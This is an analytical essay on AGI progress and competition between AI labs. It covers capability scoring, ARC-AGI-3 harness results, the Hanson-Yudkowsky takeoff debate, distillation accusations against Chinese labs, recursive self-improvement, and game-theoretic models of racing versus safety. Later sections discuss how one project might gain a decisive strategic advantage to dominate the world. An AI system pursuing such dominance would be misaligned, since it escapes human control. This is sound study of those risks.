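| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

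The total score rose by 30 points in 29 months, but three components did not change. Neither model could store new information long term. The tests for this include recalling yesterday's conversation and following a formatting rule explained earlier in the week. Both models also scored zero for avoiding invented answers, which lowered their retrieval scores.

An AI system's strong components can hide its weak ones. Developers load entire codebases into a large context window in place of long-term memory, and connect models to search engines to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that a large context window fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. If they are right, the lack of long-term memory will show up over a month of work but not in an hour-long test.

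Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage would get nine points for its speed, yet it is doubtful whether a system that retains nothing between sessions is general at all. Reynolds also criticises testing each system only once. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede the first objection. They warn that a model with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

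The totals are also less exact than they look, because people grade the models by hand from task descriptions and examples, and two graders can reach different results. And GPT-5 was well behind the best models by December 2026.

The list of components may be incomplete. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from August 2025, compares AI with the films shown each year at a computer graphics conference. Every year the films added something that had been missing, such as shadows or the way hair moves, which made the previous year's films look cartoonish for the first time. The last missing component of a general system could likewise be one that nobody has thought to test.

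### Why the last missing part can cause a jump

If a task needs several abilities at once, and each works a certain share of the time, the success rate is the product of those shares:

success rate = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

A system with five abilities, four of which work 95% of the time and the fifth only 20%, succeeds 0.95^4 × 0.2, or 16%, of the time. Raising the fifth ability to 90% lifts success to 73%. If a second system's five abilities all work 60% of the time, raising each to 70% lifts success only from 8% to 17%. The first system's abilities improved by a total of 70 percentage points and the second's by 50, but spreading 70 points evenly over the second system's abilities would still bring its success rate to only 22%.

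The formula assumes that the abilities fail independently, but real failures tend to cluster, since a confusing task can cause reasoning and planning to fail together. The jump still occurs regardless of how the failures overlap, because the first system succeeds at most 20% of the time before its fifth ability improves and at least 70% of the time afterwards.

The jump shrinks if strong parts can make up for weak ones. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages that covers the range of possibilities. For n components with scores s₁ to sₙ, the combined score is

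M = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p = 1, the formula is the ordinary average, in which a strength fully offsets a weakness. As p falls, weak components count for more. The formula becomes the geometric mean (the nth root of the product) at p = 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and for very negative values only the lowest score matters. Here is the first system again under each rule. These index scores are not comparable with the success rates above.

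| How the parts combine | Fifth ability at 20% | Fifth ability at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 80% | 94% |
| Geometric mean | 70% | 94% |
| Harmonic mean | 54% | 94% |
| Weakest part only | 20% | 90% |

Fourati applied the formula to the component scores of Hendrycks and colleagues and averaged the results from p = −1 to p = 1. GPT-5 fell from 58% under the ordinary average (a point more than in the table of components) to 24%, and GPT-4 fell from 27% to 7%. Fourati then considered a hypothetical successor identical to GPT-5 except that it scored 30% instead of zero on memory storage. Its ordinary average would be three points higher than GPT-5's, while its stricter score would be more than double, at about 55%.

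The 24% figure depends heavily on how zeros are handled, though. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Replacing GPT-5's zero with 1% instead would raise the score to about 36%, even though the difference in the model's memory would be too small to notice.

The right rule for combining components depends on the job. Translating a letter doesn't require long-term memory, but running a three-month project is hard without it. Effective long-term memory might therefore add little to an average over many short tests, such as the ECI, and still make a class of jobs possible for the first time.

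### The slowest part sets the date

A company that develops its parts in parallel has the full set only when the slowest one is ready, and it still has to join them:

time to a working system = time to the slowest part + integration time

If three parts will be ready in two, three and five years and integration takes one more year, the system will be ready in six years. Finishing the two-year part a year early doesn't change that date. If the five-year part takes only 2.5 years, the three-year part becomes the slowest, and the system will be ready in four years.

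Uncertainty tends to push the date back further. Suppose each of three parts is equally likely to take two years or four. Each part takes three years on average, but there is only a one in eight chance that all three are ready after two. The average wait for the last part is 3.75 years. With ten such parts, it is almost exactly four. A forecaster can therefore have a sensible estimate for every part and still be too optimistic about the whole.

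The rule can also be too pessimistic. Engineers can join the first two parts while they wait for the third. If adding the third then takes four months instead of a year, the system is ready after five years and four months. A workaround, such as a large context window in place of memory, can make a system useful for many jobs before the slowest part exists.

A company can lead on most components and still finish second. For example, one company's parts might be ready in 1, 1 and 6 years, and a rival's in 3, 4 and 4. If each company then needs a year to integrate its parts, the first will finish in seven years and the rival in five. But from the end of the first year until the end of the fourth, anyone who counted finished parts would put the first company ahead.

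### What memory did for ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a rare case in which testers changed one part of a system but kept the same model. It is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all of them. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the hidden games, which OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes to the harness. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history. On the public games, Sol's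 score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but independent tests of its next flagship found a similar effect.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on the hidden games for two harnesses. The standard one lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's context management.

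| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning effort hardly mattered when the model had good memory, but it usually helped a lot when the model didn't, probably because much of that effort went into recovering what the model had already worked out. The extra effort only partly made up for the lack of good memory, and it was expensive. At max effort, the standard run cost $26,098 and scored 36 points lower than the Provider Adapter run, which cost $17,332.

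The better model mattered too. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the hidden games under the standard harness. Under the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Even with better memory, Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games. The near-perfect score needed both a strong model and a harness that preserved its work, much as the multiplication example would suggest.

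TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely quoted comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. Under the standard harness, the gap between the models was 55 points instead of 92.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The harness's memory also covers only one game. It does not let the model learn over weeks, which is the component where GPT-5 scored zero.

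Cheap additions were producing large gains well before this. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed methods such as tool use, better prompting and choosing the best of several answers, and estimated how much extra training computation would have improved test results by the same amount. Most methods were equivalent to using more than five times as much training computation, and some to more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The gains apply to particular tests, so multiplying them together wouldn't predict how a system using every method would perform.

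### Many small gains or a few large ones

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, disagreed about whether progress towards general AI would be sudden. They argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and on stage in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compared general intelligence to a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have similar brain anatomy, yet only humans built a civilisation. He called this a light suggestion, because the two lines separated long enough ago for many smaller changes to add up.

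Yudkowsky also thought that an AI could suddenly acquire far more computing power. He imagined one that needed 50 years to make its planned improvements. If 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times faster, it would need five years. But he expected the most abrupt change when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, because it could then improve the abilities it was using to do the research.

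Hanson thought the central question was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights were. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011), he argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that intelligence covers so many tasks that one insight is unlikely to transform all of them. He added that most successes in AI came when cheaper hardware let people run old methods more vigorously. He attributed the human advantage over chimpanzees to culture, which brings little benefit until a species has enough language and contact to accumulate knowledge.

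Hanson's explanation of human success also involves a threshold, though no great insight. When a task needs many abilities at once, small gains in each can produce a rapid rise in performance. A job that requires 20 abilities succeeds 12% of the time if each ability works 90% of the time, 36% if each works 95% of the time, and 82% if each works 99% of the time. A sudden improvement in what systems can do is therefore weak evidence that someone has found a key insight.

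A company can pull far ahead by keeping a single decisive insight to itself. A large lead is harder to get if progress takes hundreds of small improvements spread across many companies, because each company will usually be missing some that its rivals have.

The record since 2008 does not clearly favour either man. Yudkowsky has conceded that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, advanced faster and earlier than the view he defended against Hanson had suggested. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, and a commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* took his view to imply that each skill would need its own engineering. Large language models acquired many skills from one general method, but they did so using enormous amounts of content and computing power, which Hanson had expected to matter more than architecture.

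Large jumps in technology do happen. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on a search through 37 technological trends that found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, measured by the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* acknowledges that the search mostly covered cases that already looked promising, so the results can't be used to calculate how often technologies jump.

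Hanson's *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* compares AlphaGo Zero, a program that made an unusually large advance in the game of Go, to one big earthquake, which should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes occur. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence that such advances are common. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 and the wave of mathematical results at OpenAI may not count as two separate advances, because they came from closely related models and may share a cause.

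Eric Drexler, a technology researcher, doubted that the parts had to merge into one system. In his model, general intelligence is a large collection of services, such as interpreting requests, proposing solutions and testing them. Different firms could supply many of these services, and learning how to do a task would be a separate service from doing it. According to *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019), the researcher Rohin Shah agreed that such collections would come first but expected a single system to overtake them. He reasoned that in deep learning, one model trained on a whole task tends to beat a structure that people have designed. The systems of 2026 combine both approaches, with a single model doing most of the thinking and separate programs searching, calculating and checking.

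Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI argues that today's many methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from one process, training a base model to predict text. If so, a better base model can improve reasoning, tool use and planning together. In the five-ability example, raising all five from 60% to 90% would lift success from 8% to 59%. Pachocki also thinks that AI could find a series of simple, overlooked ways to improve pre-training as early as 2027, which is close to the break that Yudkowsky expected.

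But some large gains, such as those from step-by-step reasoning, don't show up in the base model's log-perplexity. Astra's 37-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 didn't come from a better base model either. A strong base model may well be necessary for a general system, but the evidence suggests it isn't sufficient.

### From passing tests to doing the work

Forecasters have tried to quantify the remaining work. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came with a forecast of when an AI could do all the coding work of a leading AI company's best engineers, but faster and more cheaply. In one method, called "benchmarks and gaps", the forecasters first estimated when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR. They then added time for each difference between those tasks and the real job. For example, real projects last longer, involve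 larger codebases, and seldom come with a program that immediately scores each attempt.

Suppose an AI masters the test in January 2027, and closing three such gaps would take 12, 6 and 3 months. If developers have to close them one after another, the AI is ready for the job 21 months later, in October 2028. If they can close all three at once, it is ready after 12 months, in January 2028. Adding the estimates is therefore right only if each one covers only the extra time needed after the earlier gaps have closed.

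The hardest part is knowing which gaps exist. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* noted that leading systems could solve doctoral-level problems in mathematics and science but couldn't reliably tell which questions deserved careful thought, a gap few people would have predicted.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with a new model, which put the full automation of coding several years later. The main reason was that the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The new model relies on extrapolating METR's time horizon, so someone still has to judge how long a horizon an AI needs before it can do the real job. The gaps remain, but that one judgement now accounts for much of the uncertainty about them.

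### Which parts a rival can copy

Rivals can copy the general design of a system fairly easily. OpenAI publicly explained how keeping past reasoning and summarising long histories improved its scores, so any competent team can try the same methods. Companies that lack a good base model can download an open-weight one, as Abacus.AI did. A model may even be able to build simple tools itself, without a team. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code in a separate experiment, the model built a route-finder for a maze game, added programs for fighting and for predicting the movements of patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

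The training that makes the parts work together is much harder to copy. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a rival's model may gain less from the same harness. The Provider Adapter also passes Astra's reasoning from one request to the next in a form that even ARC Prize can't read. Outsiders don't see which examples a company removed, which rewards it used to train a model to use its notes well, or which experiments failed. The delay to xAI's Grok 4.8 shows that much of this work can remain after the base model is finished.

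Tests that give every model the same simple harness can therefore miss a lead in integration. Comparing a model's score in a common harness with its score in its maker's own harness shows roughly how much the maker's system adds, and ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores. Before OpenAI explained its settings in July 2026, anyone who relied on the standard result would have seen 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex already used the two settings that tripled the model's score on the public games.

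## How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's better handling of memory stopped being exclusive once the company described it in July 2026. Leads in the models themselves are also short, but they last longer than the best-known figure suggests.

### Models and companies at the top

According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 had the highest ECI score of any released model for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. No later model has led for nearly as long. OpenAI's o1 led for 98 days, and the median lead for the 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026 was about seven weeks.

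The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024. But Epoch counts models, and a company that replaces its own best model hasn't lost the lead. GPT-5, for example, was on top for 61 days before OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro beat it. The record-setting models in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 show only nine changes of leading company:

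| Company | Took the lead with | Date | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
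| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Still ahead on 1 September |

(Epoch's analysis of GPT-4's lead dates Gemini 2.5 Pro six days earlier, which would shorten OpenAI's 200 days to 194.)

Excluding GPT-4's long lead and Anthropic's ongoing one, the median company lead lasted about 11 weeks. That median understates OpenAI's dominance. OpenAI led on 86% of the days between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, and the first four times a rival overtook it, it regained the lead within 12 weeks.

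Several of these score differences are too small to be sure that the lead changed. Claude 3 Opus took the lead from GPT-4 with a score of 126.51 against 126.19, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The ninth change may not have happened. Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in the September data, but it was 0.3 points behind in the edition Epoch used for its analysis of GPT-4's lead. Epoch acknowledges that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

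A lead on the index is also of little use to customers if they lose access to the model. ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 launched one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, but that Anthropic suspended access after a US government directive.

### How followers catch up

A follower has an easier job than the leader because it knows the next step is possible. Rivals can use a published paper, or just a working product, to judge which ideas are worth testing. Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that papers usually leave out, such as which experiments failed. A company short of chips can rent them, as Anthropic and Google do from SpaceX. It can also start from an open-weight model, as Abacus.AI did with Kimi K3.

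It is hard to say how many months any of these methods saves. The best documented is distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. The follower sends the stronger model many prompts, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and uses them as training examples. The follower can then skip some of the trial and error that produced the stronger model's skills.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic linked the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and found that they focused on reasoning, coding and tool use.

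OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House of Representatives committee that month. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's claim, in its letter, that Chinese developers had moved beyond copying a model's written reasoning and were now generating synthetic data, cleaning it on a large scale and training their models to prefer the better answers.

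In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had named. They claim that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy and significantly shortens their development times.

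This is good evidence that distillation happened on a large scale, but weak evidence about how much it helped. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but Fox News reported that the company couldn't quantify them precisely. The accusers also have a stake in the answer because they compete with these companies or want to restrict them. China rejects the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

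Less than five months after Anthropic discovered the accounts and intervened, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which brought the Chinese gap close to the smallest Epoch had recorded. This could mean that Moonshot depended on distillation less than the agencies believe, but it may also have found another way to get Claude's outputs. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts.

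American companies also routinely distill their own models, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

A follower that relies on distillation can't learn from models the leader keeps internal. It can overtake the leader, but only with its own research. Klein stressed that advanced chips still matter.

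### How a lead can grow

A lead grows if the leader's models speed up its research and the follower can't match the speedup. Suppose a follower is four months behind and keeps working at the same pace, while the leader works at one and a half times that pace for a year. Measured at the old pace, the leader makes 18 months of progress that year and the follower makes 12, so the lead grows from four months to ten.

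The backward-looking gap grows less, to 6.7 months (10 / 1.5), because the leader covered those ten months of progress at the faster pace. If the leader then returned to its old pace, this gap would keep growing for another ten months, until it reached ten months. During that time, an observer might think the leader was still pulling away, although the distance between the companies would be constant.

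The result depends heavily on how much of the speed-up the follower shares:

| Follower's pace during the year | Distance in old-pace progress | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 months | 6.7 months | 10 months |
| A quarter faster | 7 months | 4.7 months | 5.6 months |
| Half as fast again, like the leader | 4 months | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |

In the last row, the follower is exactly as far behind in capability as before. Its lag in time is a third shorter only because both companies are moving faster.

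Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether such a speed-up could sustain itself. They model a company's algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the company needs less computation to train a model to a given level. Suppose efficiency is 100 and rises by 10 a month. When it reaches 200, with the same staff and chips, its percentage growth accelerates if it rises by more than 20 a month and slows if it rises by less.

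Efficiency affects further progress in two ways. It affects it directly, because past discoveries can make new ones easier or, more often, harder to find. It also produces more capable AI, which helps with the research. Cunningham and colleagues measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

direct effect + (effect of efficiency on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research) > 1

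If the direct effect is 0.4, for example, the loop through AI has to contribute more than 0.6. A shortage of data, good human judgement or chips for experiments could weaken that loop.

They measure capability with the ECI and calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate since coding agents launched is about 9%, so they conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though they see evidence that the figure has been rising. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which may be wrong.

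However, a lead can grow well before progress becomes self-sustaining. At 14 ECI points a year, a four-month lead equals about 4.7 points. If each point makes research 9% more productive, the leader's research is 1.09^4.7, or about 1.5, times as productive as the follower's, which is the speed-up in the example above. The real advantage is probably smaller, since progress also depends on training compute and a follower can get some research help from the leader's released models. But 9% could be enough to widen a lead, even though it is too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

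METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. This doesn't show that progress has become self-sustaining, because part of the speedup came from extra staff and computing power, which don't count toward that condition.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not benefit the leader more than anyone else. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several developers whose improvements spread to one another. In this model, the field can sustain its own acceleration even if no single company could do so alone. All the companies would speed up, as in the last row of the table, without any pulling away. The model also shows that progress can be fast without being self-sustaining, and that it can become self-sustaining before anyone notices an acceleration.

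Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might improve quickly at research on algorithms but not at most economically valuable work. A company could then build a large lead in AI research that customers would hardly notice.

### When followers give up

A lead also grows if the followers stop trying. Economists have studied this in patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery takes most of the reward. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues start with two firms whose chance of success rises with experience in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. The prize is large enough to make research worthwhile for one firm, but too small to cover both firms' costs if neither gives up.

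In this model, even a tiny head start makes the follower quit immediately. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to have enough experience to make staying in worthwhile against a competitor, and the follower would then have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits at the start to save its money, even though it might have been lucky and made the discovery first.

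The follower has more reason to stay in the race if it can jump ahead. It can do this if research has two stages and chance decides who completes the first. A less experienced firm may complete that stage before the leader and become the favourite, and the former leader may then quit.

A follower can also catch up if firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay. In another version of the model, each firm advances by zero, one or two steps per round and sees its rival's move only afterwards. Moving two steps costs more than twice as much as moving one. Firms that are level near the finish both move fast, while a firm two or more steps behind quits.

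When the gap is one step, both firms have to be unpredictable. The follower would catch up if the leader always moved slowly, and would quit if the leader always moved fast, making the extra speed a waste of money. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a fast round costs 8, a slow one costs 3, and the leader is one step from the finish. The leader should then move slowly 16% of the time and the follower should quit 90% of the time, so even a one-step lead is a strong deterrent this close to the end.

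*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which firms adjust their effort as they go. In the main model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. A leader that is well ahead can therefore ease off and still tend to stay in front. But a laboratory experiment with the same title found only limited support for these predictions. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and followers did not cut back as the gap widened.

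The AI market has had room for more than one company, so the assumption that leads to early quitting doesn't fit. Anthropic and OpenAI both earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and Meta and xAI continue to invest although they are behind. The conditions for overtaking fit much better, because companies can hide their progress until release and a new method such as reasoning can work like a new stage of the race. OpenAI took the lead from Anthropic in September 2024 by being first with reasoning models.

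If companies come to believe that general AI will bring nearly all the rewards to one winner, the theory instead predicts that a clear lead could drive out rivals who would have stayed in a market they could share. Companies with government backing might stay anyway, since they don't need to make a profit.

### How large a lead would be decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. The answer depends largely on how the lead compares with the time it takes to go from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. A project with a four-month lead will finish before its rival starts if that transition takes a month, but if it takes four years, the rival will be only a little behind for nearly all of that time.

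Faster progress can therefore make a lead of a few months either more or less important. Suppose again that a follower is four months behind, and that progress becomes four times as fast. There are two simple cases:

- **Both companies speed up on the same date.** This could happen if they share methods or use the same new tools. The distance between them is still four months of old-pace progress, but the follower now covers it in one month. The leader has less time to use its advantage.
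- **Each company speeds up when its own AI reaches a certain level.** The leader gets there first and makes 16 months of old-pace progress before the follower reaches the same level. From then on the follower is still four months behind on the calendar, but four times as far behind in capability.

Measured only in calendar time, the gap shrinks in the first case and stays the same in the second, but the second is much more dangerous for the follower.

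Even a lead of 16 months' progress is decisive only if the leader can use it in the time available. An AI might find weaknesses in a rival's computer networks in a few days, but building factories or weapons takes much longer, which gives rivals and governments time to respond. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an argument by Epoch AI researchers JS Denain and Anson Ho that predictions of radical new technology often consider only how capable the AI will be, and should also seriously analyze how hard the technology is to build. If it takes years to build even with excellent designs, a follower four months behind would probably have similar designs well before the leader finished building.

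## How competition changes the choice between speed and safety

A company that is four months ahead of its nearest rival can use some of that time to test its next system more carefully, or it can release the system at once to try to keep its lead. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of this choice. These models show which conditions push companies towards speed, and why making rivals' progress visible increases the danger in one model and reduces it in another. They can't show how dangerous the real race is, because they all start from assumed numbers.

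### How a lead makes room for precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

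A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead by d. To win, the second team has to cut its own safety level to just below s − d, where s is the leader's. Winning that way is worth s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. The second team therefore holds back as long as

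s × (1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d / e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it goes right up to this limit:

leader's safety level = min(1, d / e)

Under the formula given by Armstrong and colleagues, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8 result in a safety level of 0.25 for the leader and a 75% chance of disaster. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety level to 0.05, which would make winning worth 0.05 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same amount (0.25 × 0.2), so the second team gains nothing by cutting safety that far. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a level of almost 0.3. Winning would then be worth almost 0.3 to it, compared with 0.1 for letting the leader win.

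Doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.5. A leader that is at least 0.8 ahead can take every precaution. If the top two teams are level, the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain.

In this model, a lead of 1 equals the advantage a team would gain by abandoning all its precautions. Nobody knows how to convert a lead measured in ECI points or months into that unit. The tie between Anthropic and OpenAI in late November 2026 is therefore not evidence that either company had stopped taking precautions.

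### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk before anyone knows how large the lead will be. They draw each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum. If the maximum is high, skill matters much more than taking risks. They then compare three cases, which differ in what the teams know when they choose their safety levels. With an enmity of 0.8, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

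| Range of capability | Teams | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 0 to 1 | 5 | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| 0 to 3 | 2 | 0% | 12% | 24% |
| 0 to 3 | 5 | 25% | 40% | 47% |

In every row of the table, the outcome is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. A team without this information has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in.

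When skill matters a lot, it is safer for teams to know only their own capability than to know everyone's. If teams don't know how capable their rivals are, only weak teams take risks with safety. The most capable team wins, so the winner can be dangerous only if all the teams are weak. If teams know one another's capability, the winner can be dangerous whenever the top two are close.

Adding teams raises the risk throughout the table. It can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters even more, because a large field is unlikely to contain only weak teams. With capabilities between 0 and 6, the risk is 2.8% for five teams and 3.0% for two.

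### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety levels once, so a team can't respond if a rival abandons its precautions. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can respond because they can change speed at any time.

Each firm's speed runs from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm is above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk can grow as the more capable firm gets further above the threshold.

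A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Both discount future profit at rate r.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on the firm's position:

- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move along it at speed g. If they find themselves moderately above it, they pause until it catches up.
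- A firm that is behind races until it draws level.
- A firm that is ahead chooses between racing on and letting its rival catch up, depending on which is more profitable.

Take two firms that are level at the threshold and each earn a profit of 1 at the moment. If both pace, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) and there is no hazard, so each firm's future profits are worth

1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger with an effective hazard, λ. This is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is under the real, changing hazard. Racing is then worth

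1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger:

r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ, which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow from full speed to g. Slowing down together is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by at least that amount.

For example, let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9. The cutoff is 0.5 × 1, or 0.5, so pacing should be worth more than racing. Pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.40, and racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.345, so both firms are 16% better off if both pace.

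The firms may race anyway. If one firm has a small lead and its rival will race regardless, the leader loses growth at rate (1 − g)α by slowing down and doesn't slow the rival. Racing is therefore the best response to racing as long as λ is no higher than (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. Fudenberg and Koh check this for a leader that is 0.1 ahead. If it paces until the rival draws level and then races again, its payoff is 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing throughout.

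The two cutoffs create three regions:

| Effective hazard in the example | Can both firms racing be an equilibrium? | Can both firms pacing be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

(An equilibrium is a situation in which neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone.)

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above that region, the danger is great enough that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. A more dangerous technology can therefore be easier to pace. Faster safety research also makes pacing easier, because firms give up less growth. If g were 0.75 and the hazard above the threshold were a constant 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

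In the low region, the hazard is low enough for both firms to prefer racing, but it could still be far too high for everyone else. In the model, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, so killing millions of people would be no worse for it than bankruptcy. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of the wider harm into account.

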